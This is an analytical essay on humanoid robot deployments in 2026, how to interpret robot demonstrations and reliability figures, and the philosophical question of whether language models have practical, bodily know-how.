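Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). They shipped another 16,000 from July to September, according to a later Counterpoint count cited in *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026). *The global humanoid robot index* (HumanoidMegaHub) attributes most of the growth in those three months to theme parks, shops and public venues.

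More than 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to service and guidance, 13% (roughly 2,900 robots) to manufacturing and 5% (roughly 1,100) to logistics. By comparison, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, cites a count of more than five million industrial robots at work worldwide.

Even the totals are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figure alongside a count of 19,100 for the same six months and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a count in which industrial and commercial use exceeds 70%. This could fit Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes robots hired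 out to perform. Modern Robotics & A.I. points out that many of the counts rely on what the makers report. The breakdown for 2025 was clearer, since IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

### Factory work and walking

Enough figures are available to compare three deployments. In the first, a humanoid loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding machine at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot's maker, Figure, gives the results in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. The other two use π0.6, a successor to the π0.5 policy in the Galbot team's experiments. Physical Intelligence (2026), which develops both models, published accounts by its customers Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, and Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. The packing rate and the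 laundry percentage come from Physical Intelligence's co-founder Sergey Levine, as reported in RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials*.

| | Car parts | Online orders | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Camera-guided picking and placing | VLA | VLA |
| Output | About 72 parts per hour | 165 items per hour | – |
| Human help | Target of zero interventions | 96.4% autonomy | Autonomous 92% of the time |
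| Length | 11 months, 1,250 hours of running | One full shift on video | – |
| Source of the figures | Figure | Ultra and Physical Intelligence | Weave and Physical Intelligence |

The hourly rate for car parts comes from dividing Figure's total of more than 90,000 parts by its total of 1,250 hours. Those hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, much less than 11 months of daily work. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two humanoids took part.

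heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* lists the targets that Figure had set. A full welding cycle could take at most 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. More than 99% of parts had to be placed correctly in each shift, and nobody was supposed to intervene. The robots contributed to about 30,000 cars, which works out to 150 seconds of running time per car. If each car needed one cycle, that is well above the target, but the robots may simply have spent time waiting for the production line. The accuracy target was also less strict than it sounds. A robot that placed exactly 99% of 90,000 parts correctly would misplace 900, or one every 83 minutes.

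The job required little walking, about 13 steps for each part and 1.2 million in total by Figure's estimate. Longer walks over rough ground are better documented for four-legged robots, such as the ANYmal robots in DARPA's underground contest. Humanoid inspection is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, HumanoidMegaHub reported that a Swiss aircraft manufacturer was testing a humanoid inspector on an assembly line.

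### Warehouses and laundry

Ultra's robot packs 165 items per hour, or one every 22 seconds. If its 96.4% autonomy is a share of working time, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. On the same assumption, the laundry robot's 92% means a person was in control for almost five minutes of each hour. One remote worker could therefore look after at most 12 laundry robots or 27 packing robots, and fewer in practice because several robots can need help at once. The percentages also don't show how often a robot got stuck, since five minutes could be one long rescue or thirty short ones.

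Training on recordings of the robots at work improved both robots. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the model's earlier training, missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by half. Training on Ultra's recordings raised its robot's packing rate. These results support Goldberg's proposal to put robots to work and collect data from them, although they come from the companies selling the robots and the model.

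Amazon has by far the larger fleet. It announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, along with an AI model meant to make the fleet's travel 10% more efficient. In December 2026, HumanoidMegaHub reported that a new Amazon model with 62 billion parameters was running on 500 robots. That is 0.05% of a million, though the number of installations doesn't measure how well the model works. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes another Amazon robot that moves around on its own and responds to conversational prompts. Understanding a spoken request is a separate skill from handling packages.

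An announcement also doesn't guarantee lasting use. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, in October 2025. According to a note added to the page four months later, Amazon no longer uses it in operations. Robots with learned controllers have been used more steadily in Japanese convenience stores, where the company Telexistence has more than 300, according to AWS.

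Models have done worse in tests by people who don't sell them. *The VLA Reality Check*, a talk by the makers of the PhAIL benchmark, presents results from April 2026, when four open VLAs used the same arm to move items from one bin to another. The best model achieved 5% of human throughput, and a person had to help about every four minutes. Ultra's robot did far better, but its model had trained on data from Ultra's own work, an advantage that a model downloaded and adapted for an unfamiliar picking station doesn't have.

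### Household chores

Weave also sells a stationary laundry robot for homes, Isaac 0, for about $8,000. According to *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026), it folds common garments in 30 to 90 minutes, and remote workers correct its mistakes as they happen. It can't fold large blankets, sheets or clothes that are inside out, according to *This $7,999 robot will fold (some of) your laundry* (Hart).

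Its mobile successor, Isaac 1, is supposed to make beds and pick up toys and shoes as well. Noqta reports that Weave planned the first deliveries in California for autumn 2026. The list of chores doesn't show how well Isaac 1 does them. The laundromat figures don't show this either, because laundry arrives at a table in front of the robot, while a shoe may be under a sofa.

### How to read a robot demonstration

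To judge a robot video or a reported success rate, a reader has to know how much a person controlled the robot. An operator may have guided every movement with hand controllers, or taken over only when the robot got stuck. HumanoidMegaHub, for example, describes a Swiss factory humanoid as both "teleoperated from day one" and meeting 98% reliability benchmarks. Without knowing how much of the work the operators did, a buyer can't tell whether the 98% reflects the robot's policy or the operators' skill.

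Cuts in a video can hide delays, missed grasps, and somebody putting a fallen object back. Physical Intelligence avoided this by publishing continuous shots of both jobs, including the full packing shift. Playback speed matters as much, because a load of laundry that takes an hour lasts only 15 minutes in a video played at four times normal speed. In a simulation, the clock may also have been stopped while the model was computing, as in GPT-6 Astra's walking test.

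The team may also have prepared or practised the scene. Useful tests involve moving the objects, changing the lighting or blocking a camera. In the PhAIL tests, covering the external camera lowered GR00T's score by 22 percentage points. OpenPI, another of the four models, lost only 6. A video with every camera unobstructed would not have shown this difference.

A robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, which is enough for a good video. Published success rates can also be misleading when they come from few trials. If a robot succeeds in 20 of 25 trials, its measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. A robot that fails one attempt in seven would still succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the blog itcanthink,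 discusses this problem in the public ranking RoboArena. RoboArena now marks models that have had few trials, and one of these was competing for first place.

A robot that succeeds on a higher share of attempts may still finish fewer items per hour. Suppose one robot takes four minutes per item and succeeds 99% of the time, while another takes one minute and succeeds 90% of the time. The slow robot finishes about 15 items per hour and fails once in almost seven hours. The fast one finishes 54 items per hour but fails six times. If a worker needs five minutes to clear up each failure, the fast robot takes up half of that worker's time. The better choice then depends on wages and on the damage a failure causes.

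### Reliability over many steps

Small failure rates add up when a job has many steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the robot completes the whole job with a probability of

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one job in five fails. To complete 99% of the jobs, it would need to succeed at 99.95% of the steps.

Recovery changes the result considerably. If the robot notices and repairs a fraction r of its failures, its effective success rate per step rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). The last column of the table assumes that it repairs nine failures out of ten:

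| Success per step | 20 steps without recovery | 20 steps with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.8% |

Repairing nine in ten failures raises the completion rate as much as making the original steps fail a tenth as often. This helps explain why Astra did so much better on RoboDojo when it was allowed more steps. A remote worker who frees a stuck laundry robot raises the completion rate in the same way, so that rate means little without the intervention rate.

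The calculation has limits. As Astra's trials showed, a robot can't repair a failure that it doesn't detect or that is permanent. Each repair also takes time, so hourly output falls even if the job eventually succeeds. But failures often share a cause. If poor light makes several steps fail in the same run, the failures are concentrated in fewer jobs, so more than 82% of jobs can finish even though the average success rate per step is the same.

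### What remains unreliable, and where scripts are better

Companies seldom publish failure rates by type of movement, so the best figures still come from experiments. Without demonstrations, Astra failed every attempt to insert a plug with a real robot. Even policies with extensive practice failed roughly half of their simulated trials with tools, and they often missed the target when turning an object between the fingers. The laundromat results suggest that robots handle cloth better when the garments are familiar, but Weave's home robot still cannot handle sheets and blankets.

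Scripted machines have an advantage wherever engineers can fix the position of the work. At BMW, the humanoids only put the sheet metal in place, and a conventional six-axis robot then welded it and moved it on. Manufacturers commonly rate such arms to return to a programmed point within a tenth of a millimetre, and a weld needs that precision every time. The learned controllers that moved the arm on Xu and colleagues' quadruped missed their targets by about 3 cm in simulation, although they also had to control a walking body. A scripted robot can also run as fast as its motors and the process allow, because it doesn't have to locate the part or calculate how to grip it.

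Ultra's packing job is at the other extreme, with items, soft packaging and customers' procedures that vary so much that, according to the company, conventional automation was too rigid to be practical. Loading the welding machine falls between the two. The parts were always of the same few kinds, but their positions in the racks and bins varied slightly, so the robot had to adjust. An engineer could remove those differences with better racks and feeders, so whether a humanoid is worth buying for such a job depends partly on the cost of that equipment.

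## Whether language models have practical knowledge

The robot experiments are also relevant to the broader claim that language models have acquired general practical knowledge. People use that phrase for at least four abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee having the others.

| Ability | Riding a bicycle | Turning a cylinder between the fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Stating how the task is done | Explaining that the rider steers towards the side of a fall | Explaining that some fingers hold while others move |
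| Planning it | Choosing a speed and a line through a bend | Choosing the order in which the fingers let go |
| Adjusting a movement under feedback | Turning the handlebar further when the lean grows | Pressing harder when the cylinder starts to slip |
| Performing it reliably | Riding to work every day without falling | Keeping the cylinder turning in every run |

A retired cycling coach may be able to explain how to take a bend and plan a race without being fit to ride in it, while a ten-year-old can ride to school without being able to explain how. Machines can also have one ability without the other. The walking policy of the small MiNI-Q quadruped constantly adjusts the robot's legs, but it contains no language, so it can't state anything.

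Language models are strongest at stating and planning, but GPT-6 Astra can also adjust some movements. With touch readings, it could guide a tube into a hole but could not keep a cylinder turning in a simulated hand. Its reliability also varies by task. On real robots, it nearly always succeeded in picking up and placing rigid objects but never inserted a plug. Whether a model has practical knowledge therefore has to be judged separately for each task and ability.

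### Knowing how and knowing facts

Philosophers have debated since the 1940s whether a skill is just a set of known facts. Ryle (1945) argues in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that it is not. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

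Ryle argues that learning a further fact about how to apply the maxims would not be enough for the opponent, because he could apply that fact stupidly too. He would then need another fact about applying that one, and so on without end. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering facts, nobody could begin. Ryle concludes that applying knowledge is itself a skill, which shows in how somebody acts and doesn't require them to recite anything inwardly.

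A system trained on text learns a great many maxims, but on Ryle's view, writing fluently about cycling doesn't show that it can ride. Ryle looks for the knowledge in the performance, so a robot that rode well and corrected its own mistakes would have a strong claim to know how to ride. A language model that controls a robot directly often writes out its reasons before it issues a command, which resembles the view Ryle attacked, that intelligent action requires thinking through reasons first. In the locomotion tests by Berman and colleagues, longer reasoning of this kind clearly helped only one model.

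The usual reply to Ryle is that people can use a fact without considering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, using the knowledge that this will open it, without putting the thought into words. If people can act on facts this directly, Ryle's endless series never starts.

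*Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson 2001) defends the view that Ryle rejected. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarises the account using the example of Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the account needs that last condition. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way the beginner could swim too. The beginner now knows this fact but still doesn't know how to swim.

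The words "for her" pose a problem for a language model because text about cycling describes what people can do with human bodies. A model may therefore know how one rides a bicycle without knowing how a particular robot, with its own legs, motors and delays, could ride one.

The practical mode of presentation is harder to define. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese proposes thinking of it as something like a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that the system can execute. If a robot has a ready-made grasping function, "grasp the cup" can be one such operation, but if it accepts only joint angles, the program has to break the task down into those angles. On this proposal, whether a model knows how to fetch a cup depends partly on which functions engineers have supplied. The *CaP-X* experiments fit this well, since models succeeded less often as the researchers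 removed ready-made functions.

Critics find the idea of a practical mode of presentation obscure. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, points out that Stanley and Williamson themselves called explaining it "quite a substantial philosophical task". Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it can't solve the beginner's problem. The explanation may also be circular. On Pavese's version, thinking of a task practically already requires the ability to carry out its parts, so that ability, rather than knowledge of a fact, may explain the practical knowledge.

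The difference between Pavese's and Ryle's views matters less for a robot test than it might seem, because on either view a text-trained model would have to show that it can produce instructions the robot's body can execute.

### Tacit knowledge and bodily skill

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the bicycle as an example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. If the lean angle is θ and the speed is v, the radius R of the curve that balances the lean satisfies

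1/R = g·tan θ / v²

To stay balanced at a given lean, a cyclist has to steer a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed. For a lean of 2 degrees, the radius is about 73 m at 5 m/s but only 18 m at half that speed, so a slow rider has to turn the handlebar much more. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and Polanyi observed that learning it doesn't teach anybody to ride. He wrote more generally in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". This suggests a limit on what language models can learn from text, because people can't write down knowledge they can't put into words.

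But a program may be able to use a balancing formula that is useless to a cyclist, because it can evaluate the formula several times a second. The hand-written controller that MIT used to balance its Atlas humanoid solved far longer equations about 800 times a second. Polanyi's observation about cyclists therefore doesn't show that balance is beyond explicit rules. Engineers still have to find the gains, delays and friction values that the rule omits, often by trial and error. People's writing may also contain traces of their unstated knowledge, such as advice to pedal faster when the bicycle wobbles, and a language model could combine many such traces.

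Hubert Dreyfus put more weight on the body, arguing in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on having a body and being involved in a situation, and that nobody can reproduce it by writing down rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe how a learner becomes an expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an expert has met so many situations that he responds correctly without consulting a rule. On this account, text would give a model plenty of rules for novices and experts' stories about their work, but not the practice that made them experts.

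Dreyfus wrote mainly about programs built from explicit rules and symbols, and neural networks don't work that way. He accepted this in a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), but doubted that a network would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs. Learned walking policies support part of his view, because they acquire their skill through practice rather than from instructions. However, most of that practice happens in a simulator, often with bodies that look nothing like ours. Language models can be given practice too. The Qwen model behind RoMA-27B almost always failed at household tasks until it had trained on thousands of Astra's successful attempts. If Dreyfus's argument explains why language models fail, then what they lack is practice, which further training can supply.

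### Evidence that models have some of it

The most direct evidence is zero-shot control, in which a model performs a task without demonstrations or training for it. Astra outranked every learned policy on the RoboDojo benchmark this way, and it coped even with upside-down camera images. A system that could only recite instructions would fail at this, so Astra can adjust its movements to what happens, at least when it is moving rigid objects with grippers. It still failed most of its trials. If Astra's training included recordings of robots, the result is also weaker evidence of what models can learn from text and ordinary pictures.

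*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge in a way that helps describe such partial competence. A language model has "instrumental knowledge" if it can perform a wide range of the tasks people give it. "Worldly knowledge" also requires an internal model of the world whose structure matches the real world's, with objects that have shapes and respond to forces.

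They illustrate the difference with a question about balance. When asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box all ten times. They then replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", and GPT-4 answered wrongly eight times out of ten. The new words would be unlikely to mislead somebody who imagined the objects. GPT-4 may have relied on how often certain phrases occur together, which works less well for rarer phrases. Newer models may well pass this test, but it shows that a model can answer correctly without understanding the forces.

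Predicting text might still lead a model to build a picture of the world, because a compact description of what produced the text makes prediction easier. Yildirim and Paul's best example is a small language model that other researchers trained on random legal games of Othello, written as lists of moves. The researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the network's internal activity. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

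This took more than a million training examples for a game in which each square has only three possible states. A hand holding a cylinder involves continuous angles, forces and friction. Even colours, which people write about constantly, may be poorly captured, although three numbers are enough to specify each one. One study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between the distances between colours inside a language model and the distances that people perceive.

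Yildirim and Paul suggest that a language model represents the world only as precisely as its common tasks require. Text about a spilled drink usually requires only a rough idea of which way the liquid will run, and rarely its exact path. Much text depends on the fact that dropped objects fall, but hardly any depends on how much harder a ring finger must press when the index finger lets go. This would produce models that plan well and control forces badly, which is roughly the pattern in the robot experiments.

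Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up. It has tacit knowledge if it contains no written rule, but some internal structure corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. It merely conforms to the rule if its behaviour happens to fit.

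Budding's evidence comes from experiments that edit a model's internal associations. In one, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris. The model then mentioned the Brandenburg Gate when describing a walk to the tower, so the edit affected more than one memorised sentence.

The argument concerns facts and rules of meaning, and Budding doesn't extend it to motor skill. In a comparable test for cycling, researchers would look for a part of the model that represents the bicycle's lean, change it from 2 degrees to 4, and check whether the model commands a curve about twice as tight. The experiments with Astra measured its commands and their results, not what happened inside it, so they can't distinguish tacit knowledge of a balance rule from behaviour that merely fits the rule.

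### Evidence that something is missing

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes a bare language model from the larger system that contains it. The bare model calculates which words are likely to follow other words. It may correctly name Burundi as the country south of Rwanda, but it cannot check this against the world, so it doesn't hold beliefs any more than an encyclopedia does. A larger system could count as having beliefs if it could revise them in response to evidence.

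Putting a language model in a robot does not automatically give it practical knowledge. Shanahan discusses SayCan, a robot system in which a language model rates how useful each available action, such as finding a sponge, would be after a spill. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to rate whether each action is currently possible, and the robot takes the action with the best combined rating. The language model's ratings do not depend on whether there is a sponge in the room.

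Direct control has since closed part of this gap. In one trial, Astra used new images to correct its confusion of forwards and backwards. But its weights stay the same, so the correction is lost after the trial unless the software saves a note, whereas a cyclist who has learned to handle a wobble keeps the skill.

#### Words for movements

Another line of research tests whether language models associate words with the body as people do. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from thousands of people. For "flower", for example, the questions included how exciting it is and how much people experience it by smelling or through actions of the torso. At first, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how human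 beings experience each word.

A model counted as matching people on a question unless there was credible evidence that it agreed with individual raters less than the raters agreed with each other.

| Type of question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense or movement, such as emotion or size | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movements of parts of the body | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

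There is a clear decline from top to bottom, and GPT-4 has a clear lead. For hand and arm actions, its ratings matched individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings matched each other. It was weaker elsewhere. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports a correlation of 0.58 with people's average ratings for the feet and legs, compared with over 0.90 for whether a word is pleasant.

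Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was trained on images, and its improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest on questions related to vision. The pattern was similar but weaker for Gemini and PaLM. The companies disclose little about how they train their models, so Xu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of images.

They suggest that the results on movement may be poor because texts describe movements less often than other features, or because people's concepts of movement depend more on having a body. Better data could correct the first problem but perhaps not the second.

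*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether language models have practical knowledge. It compares how GPT-4o-mini and people arrange words by similarity, with two words close together if they involve similar senses and movements. The correlation between the two arrangements was 0.192, and it rose to 0.724 after the model was trained on English human ratings. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses, with no ratings of movement, raised the correlation for English movement features from 0.105 to 0.345.

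A network trained on text can evidently learn these associations without a body, but the ratings came from people, who do have bodies. The improvement also depended on the form of the task. When the researchers presented sensory information as questions and answers, the correlation for movement rose only to 0.140.

These ratings do not measure motor skill. Somebody can rate "pedalling" high for leg movement without being able to pedal, and a cyclist might fill in the questionnaire badly. The ratings test something close to the ability to state how a task is done. Poor ratings would be a reason to doubt that a model has absorbed much about movement from text, but GPT-4's ratings for the hand were good, even though current models perform worst with hands.

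#### Whether pictures help

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on knowledge that people normally gain through their senses. One part of the benchmark checks whether a model's internal representation of a word such as "small" is closer to "little" than to "big". The models got between 50% and 72% of these comparisons right, and BERT, an early text-only model, scored highest.

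The other part has 1,400 multiple-choice questions in words, such as which fruit has the roughest skin or whether a person's elbows are above the hips when the hands are behind the back.

| | Students | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.0% | 69.0% |
| Hearing, touch, taste and smell | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| Vision, including shapes and body positions | 85.2% | 60.0% |

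The model did slightly better than the students on the senses it lacked entirely. Writers often mention that pineapples are rough, so text is a good source for such facts. It is a worse source for the result of folding a rectangle or moving a limb, which the model has to work out. In four pairs of models, the version with added training on images scored an average of only 2.3 percentage points higher than the version without it.

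One of the hardest questions is how the distance between the knee and the hip changes when a leg makes a whipping motion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that it decreases because the leg bends. The thigh bone keeps this distance almost constant, and inverse kinematics relies on such fixed lengths. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models have a general weakness in spatial reasoning, since the errors weren't limited to particular shapes or body parts. Training GPT-4o-mini on such questions raised its score from 58% to 79%, but it still scored well below people on the spatial questions.

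All these models are much older than Astra, which can locate a tube by writing a short program for the camera geometry. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well current models reason about space. The finding that pictures alone added so little is more relevant, because a photograph doesn't record how objects respond when somebody pushes them.

### Four explanations for the failures

A model that fails to move a robot may lack the necessary knowledge, but it may also process visual input poorly, have to use an unsuitable form of command, or respond too late. Each explanation predicts that a different change would help.

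| Explanation | What should help | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Examples and practice | With a memory of earlier attempts, Astra picked up small objects in 8 of 9 trials instead of 0 of 9 | GPT-5.4 wrote a program that balanced a quadruped but was far worse at balancing it directly |
| Poor perception | Better measurements | Touch raised Astra's success at inserting a tube from 31% to 99% | Astra could not keep a cylinder turning even with its exact position and speed |
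| Unsuitable commands | Another way of writing the same movement | GPT-4 kept a quadruped up 72% of the time with whole numbers and 14% with decimals | The PASSAGE planner walked a humanoid to its goal with the same format that Astra used |
| Latency | Stopping the clock while the model answers | GPT-4 and Astra walked simulated quadrupeds when the simulator waited | Astra's humanoid fell or stalled although the simulator waited |

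Latency is the easiest to judge. It rules out unaided real-time balance, but it can't have caused failures that happened with the physics paused.

Poor perception explains Astra's failures on some tasks but not others. A hand often hides the hole from the camera, so Astra lacked information that touch would have supplied. In the turning test, the simulator gave Astra nearly all the information, including contact readings. Astra might still have misunderstood the numbers, but interpreting contact readings requires knowing how a slipping cylinder would change them, which makes poor perception hard to separate from missing knowledge.

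Some changes of command format also move work from the model to other software, which complicates the evidence. Rewriting decimals as whole numbers leaves the whole movement to the model, so GPT-4's improvement is good evidence that the notation was a problem. But when Astra specifies hand positions instead of joint angles, inverse kinematics calculates the angles, and when it sends a walking speed, a learned policy controls nearly all of the movement. Success with such commands doesn't show that the model knew how to make the movement and only lacked a way to express it. PASSAGE's success shows that the humanoid's format can describe a good walk, but engineers had trained PASSAGE to use that format.

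The results suggest that the model already has most of the general facts. The memory that helped Astra pick up small objects contained only a record of this arm's own attempts, not general instructions on grasping. A beginner on an unfamiliar bicycle needs similar information, such as how sharply the brakes grip.

The quadruped result is more puzzling, because GPT-5.4 could write down a rule for balancing but couldn't follow one when it had to choose each command itself. The model resembles Ryle's chess player, who knows the maxims but can't apply them. None of the four explanations fully explains this, since the simulator waited for each command and the model knew enough to write a working program. The program may have succeeded because it repeats exact arithmetic every cycle. But GPT-5.4 may also have remembered a published controller without understanding why it works.

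A cleaner test would use one task and change one thing at a time. For the cylinder, researchers could keep the exact measurements and the paused clock, and vary only the commands or the amount of practice. If hundreds of attempts with notes made no difference, lack of experience with that particular hand would be a much less likely explanation.

### When another network moves the robot

When a language model tells a humanoid to walk to a table and a learned policy moves the robot's legs, the skill of walking belongs to the policy. The earlier experiments show this, because a humanoid could walk with a simple script in Astra's place but barely made progress when Astra had to compose the steps.

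The language model needs a different kind of knowledge. It can't make the movements itself, but it has to have information about what the policy can do. The planner that Jetti and colleagues trained for a quadruped lacked some of this knowledge because it had no information about which side the policy used for pushing.

Even if a whole robot knows how to walk, which Shanahan's distinction allows, it doesn't follow that the language model inside it does. People also delegate movement. A cyclist doesn't consciously choose the force in each muscle, and much of the work happens in the spinal cord and the cerebellum. We still credit the cyclist with the skill, but the cyclist is the whole person, so the comparison supports crediting the whole robot. It no more shows that the language model knows how to walk than that a cyclist's speech areas know how to ride. Engineers can also replace the language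 model without the robot having to learn to walk again.

Neither a VLA nor RoMA-27B has this division, because the skill and the language are in the same network. The skill still came from robot training, not from text.

A language model that writes rewards or supervises training is more like a coach. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, a ski instructor who can explain a stunt but not perform it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanley and Williamson think the instructor may know how to do the stunt, while their opponents would grant only that the instructor knows how one does it. On either view, the instructor's knowledge consists of being able to explain and plan the stunt, and a language model that writes a good reward has shown only this kind of knowledge about the movement.

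Even a successful joint performance may not show that the language model contributed anything. In another example from the encyclopedia, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. He doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she unconsciously taps her cigarette packet. She annoys him every time without knowing how. Something similar happened in the disk-stacking trial that succeeded despite two of Astra's corrections.

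### The paralysed expert

A pianist who loses both arms can no longer play, but many philosophers would say that she still knows how. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, makes the same point with an expert omelette maker. Others, including Noë in *Against intellectualism* (2005), distinguish having a general ability from being able to use it in the present circumstances. On this view, the pianist keeps her general ability and lacks only the arms. Someone could similarly argue that language models have practical knowledge and lack only a body.

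The comparison with the pianist assumes that the model has the skill, which is what it is meant to prove. We credit the pianist with the skill because she used to play, but a language model has no such past. Researchers can also give the model a body, which doctors can't do for her, and test whether it has the skill. Astra failed the turning test even though it had a simulated hand that already held the cylinder.

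But the test was harder than regaining the use of one's own arms, because a person whose arms recover can move them without calculating angles, while Astra had to write its commands as numbers. No pianist could play a scale by typing in the angle of every finger joint. A fair control group for Astra would be people with skilled hands who use the same commands, measurements and pauses. They would probably fail at first, but if they had the skill, they should improve quickly, because they would only need to learn the controls.

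By that standard, the comparison with a paralysed expert suits some tasks better than others. Astra needed only a record of earlier failures to pick up small objects, and Claude Opus 5.5 learned to operate a toaster with a jointed hand in at most 20 attempts. Both cases resemble somebody getting used to new controls. Astra's attempts to walk a humanoid look more like a beginner's, because they improved only after the team had given Astra a recording of walking and changed its gait settings. A pianist with new arms would not usually need a demonstration of playing, although five attempts are too few to tell how far Astra could have progressed.
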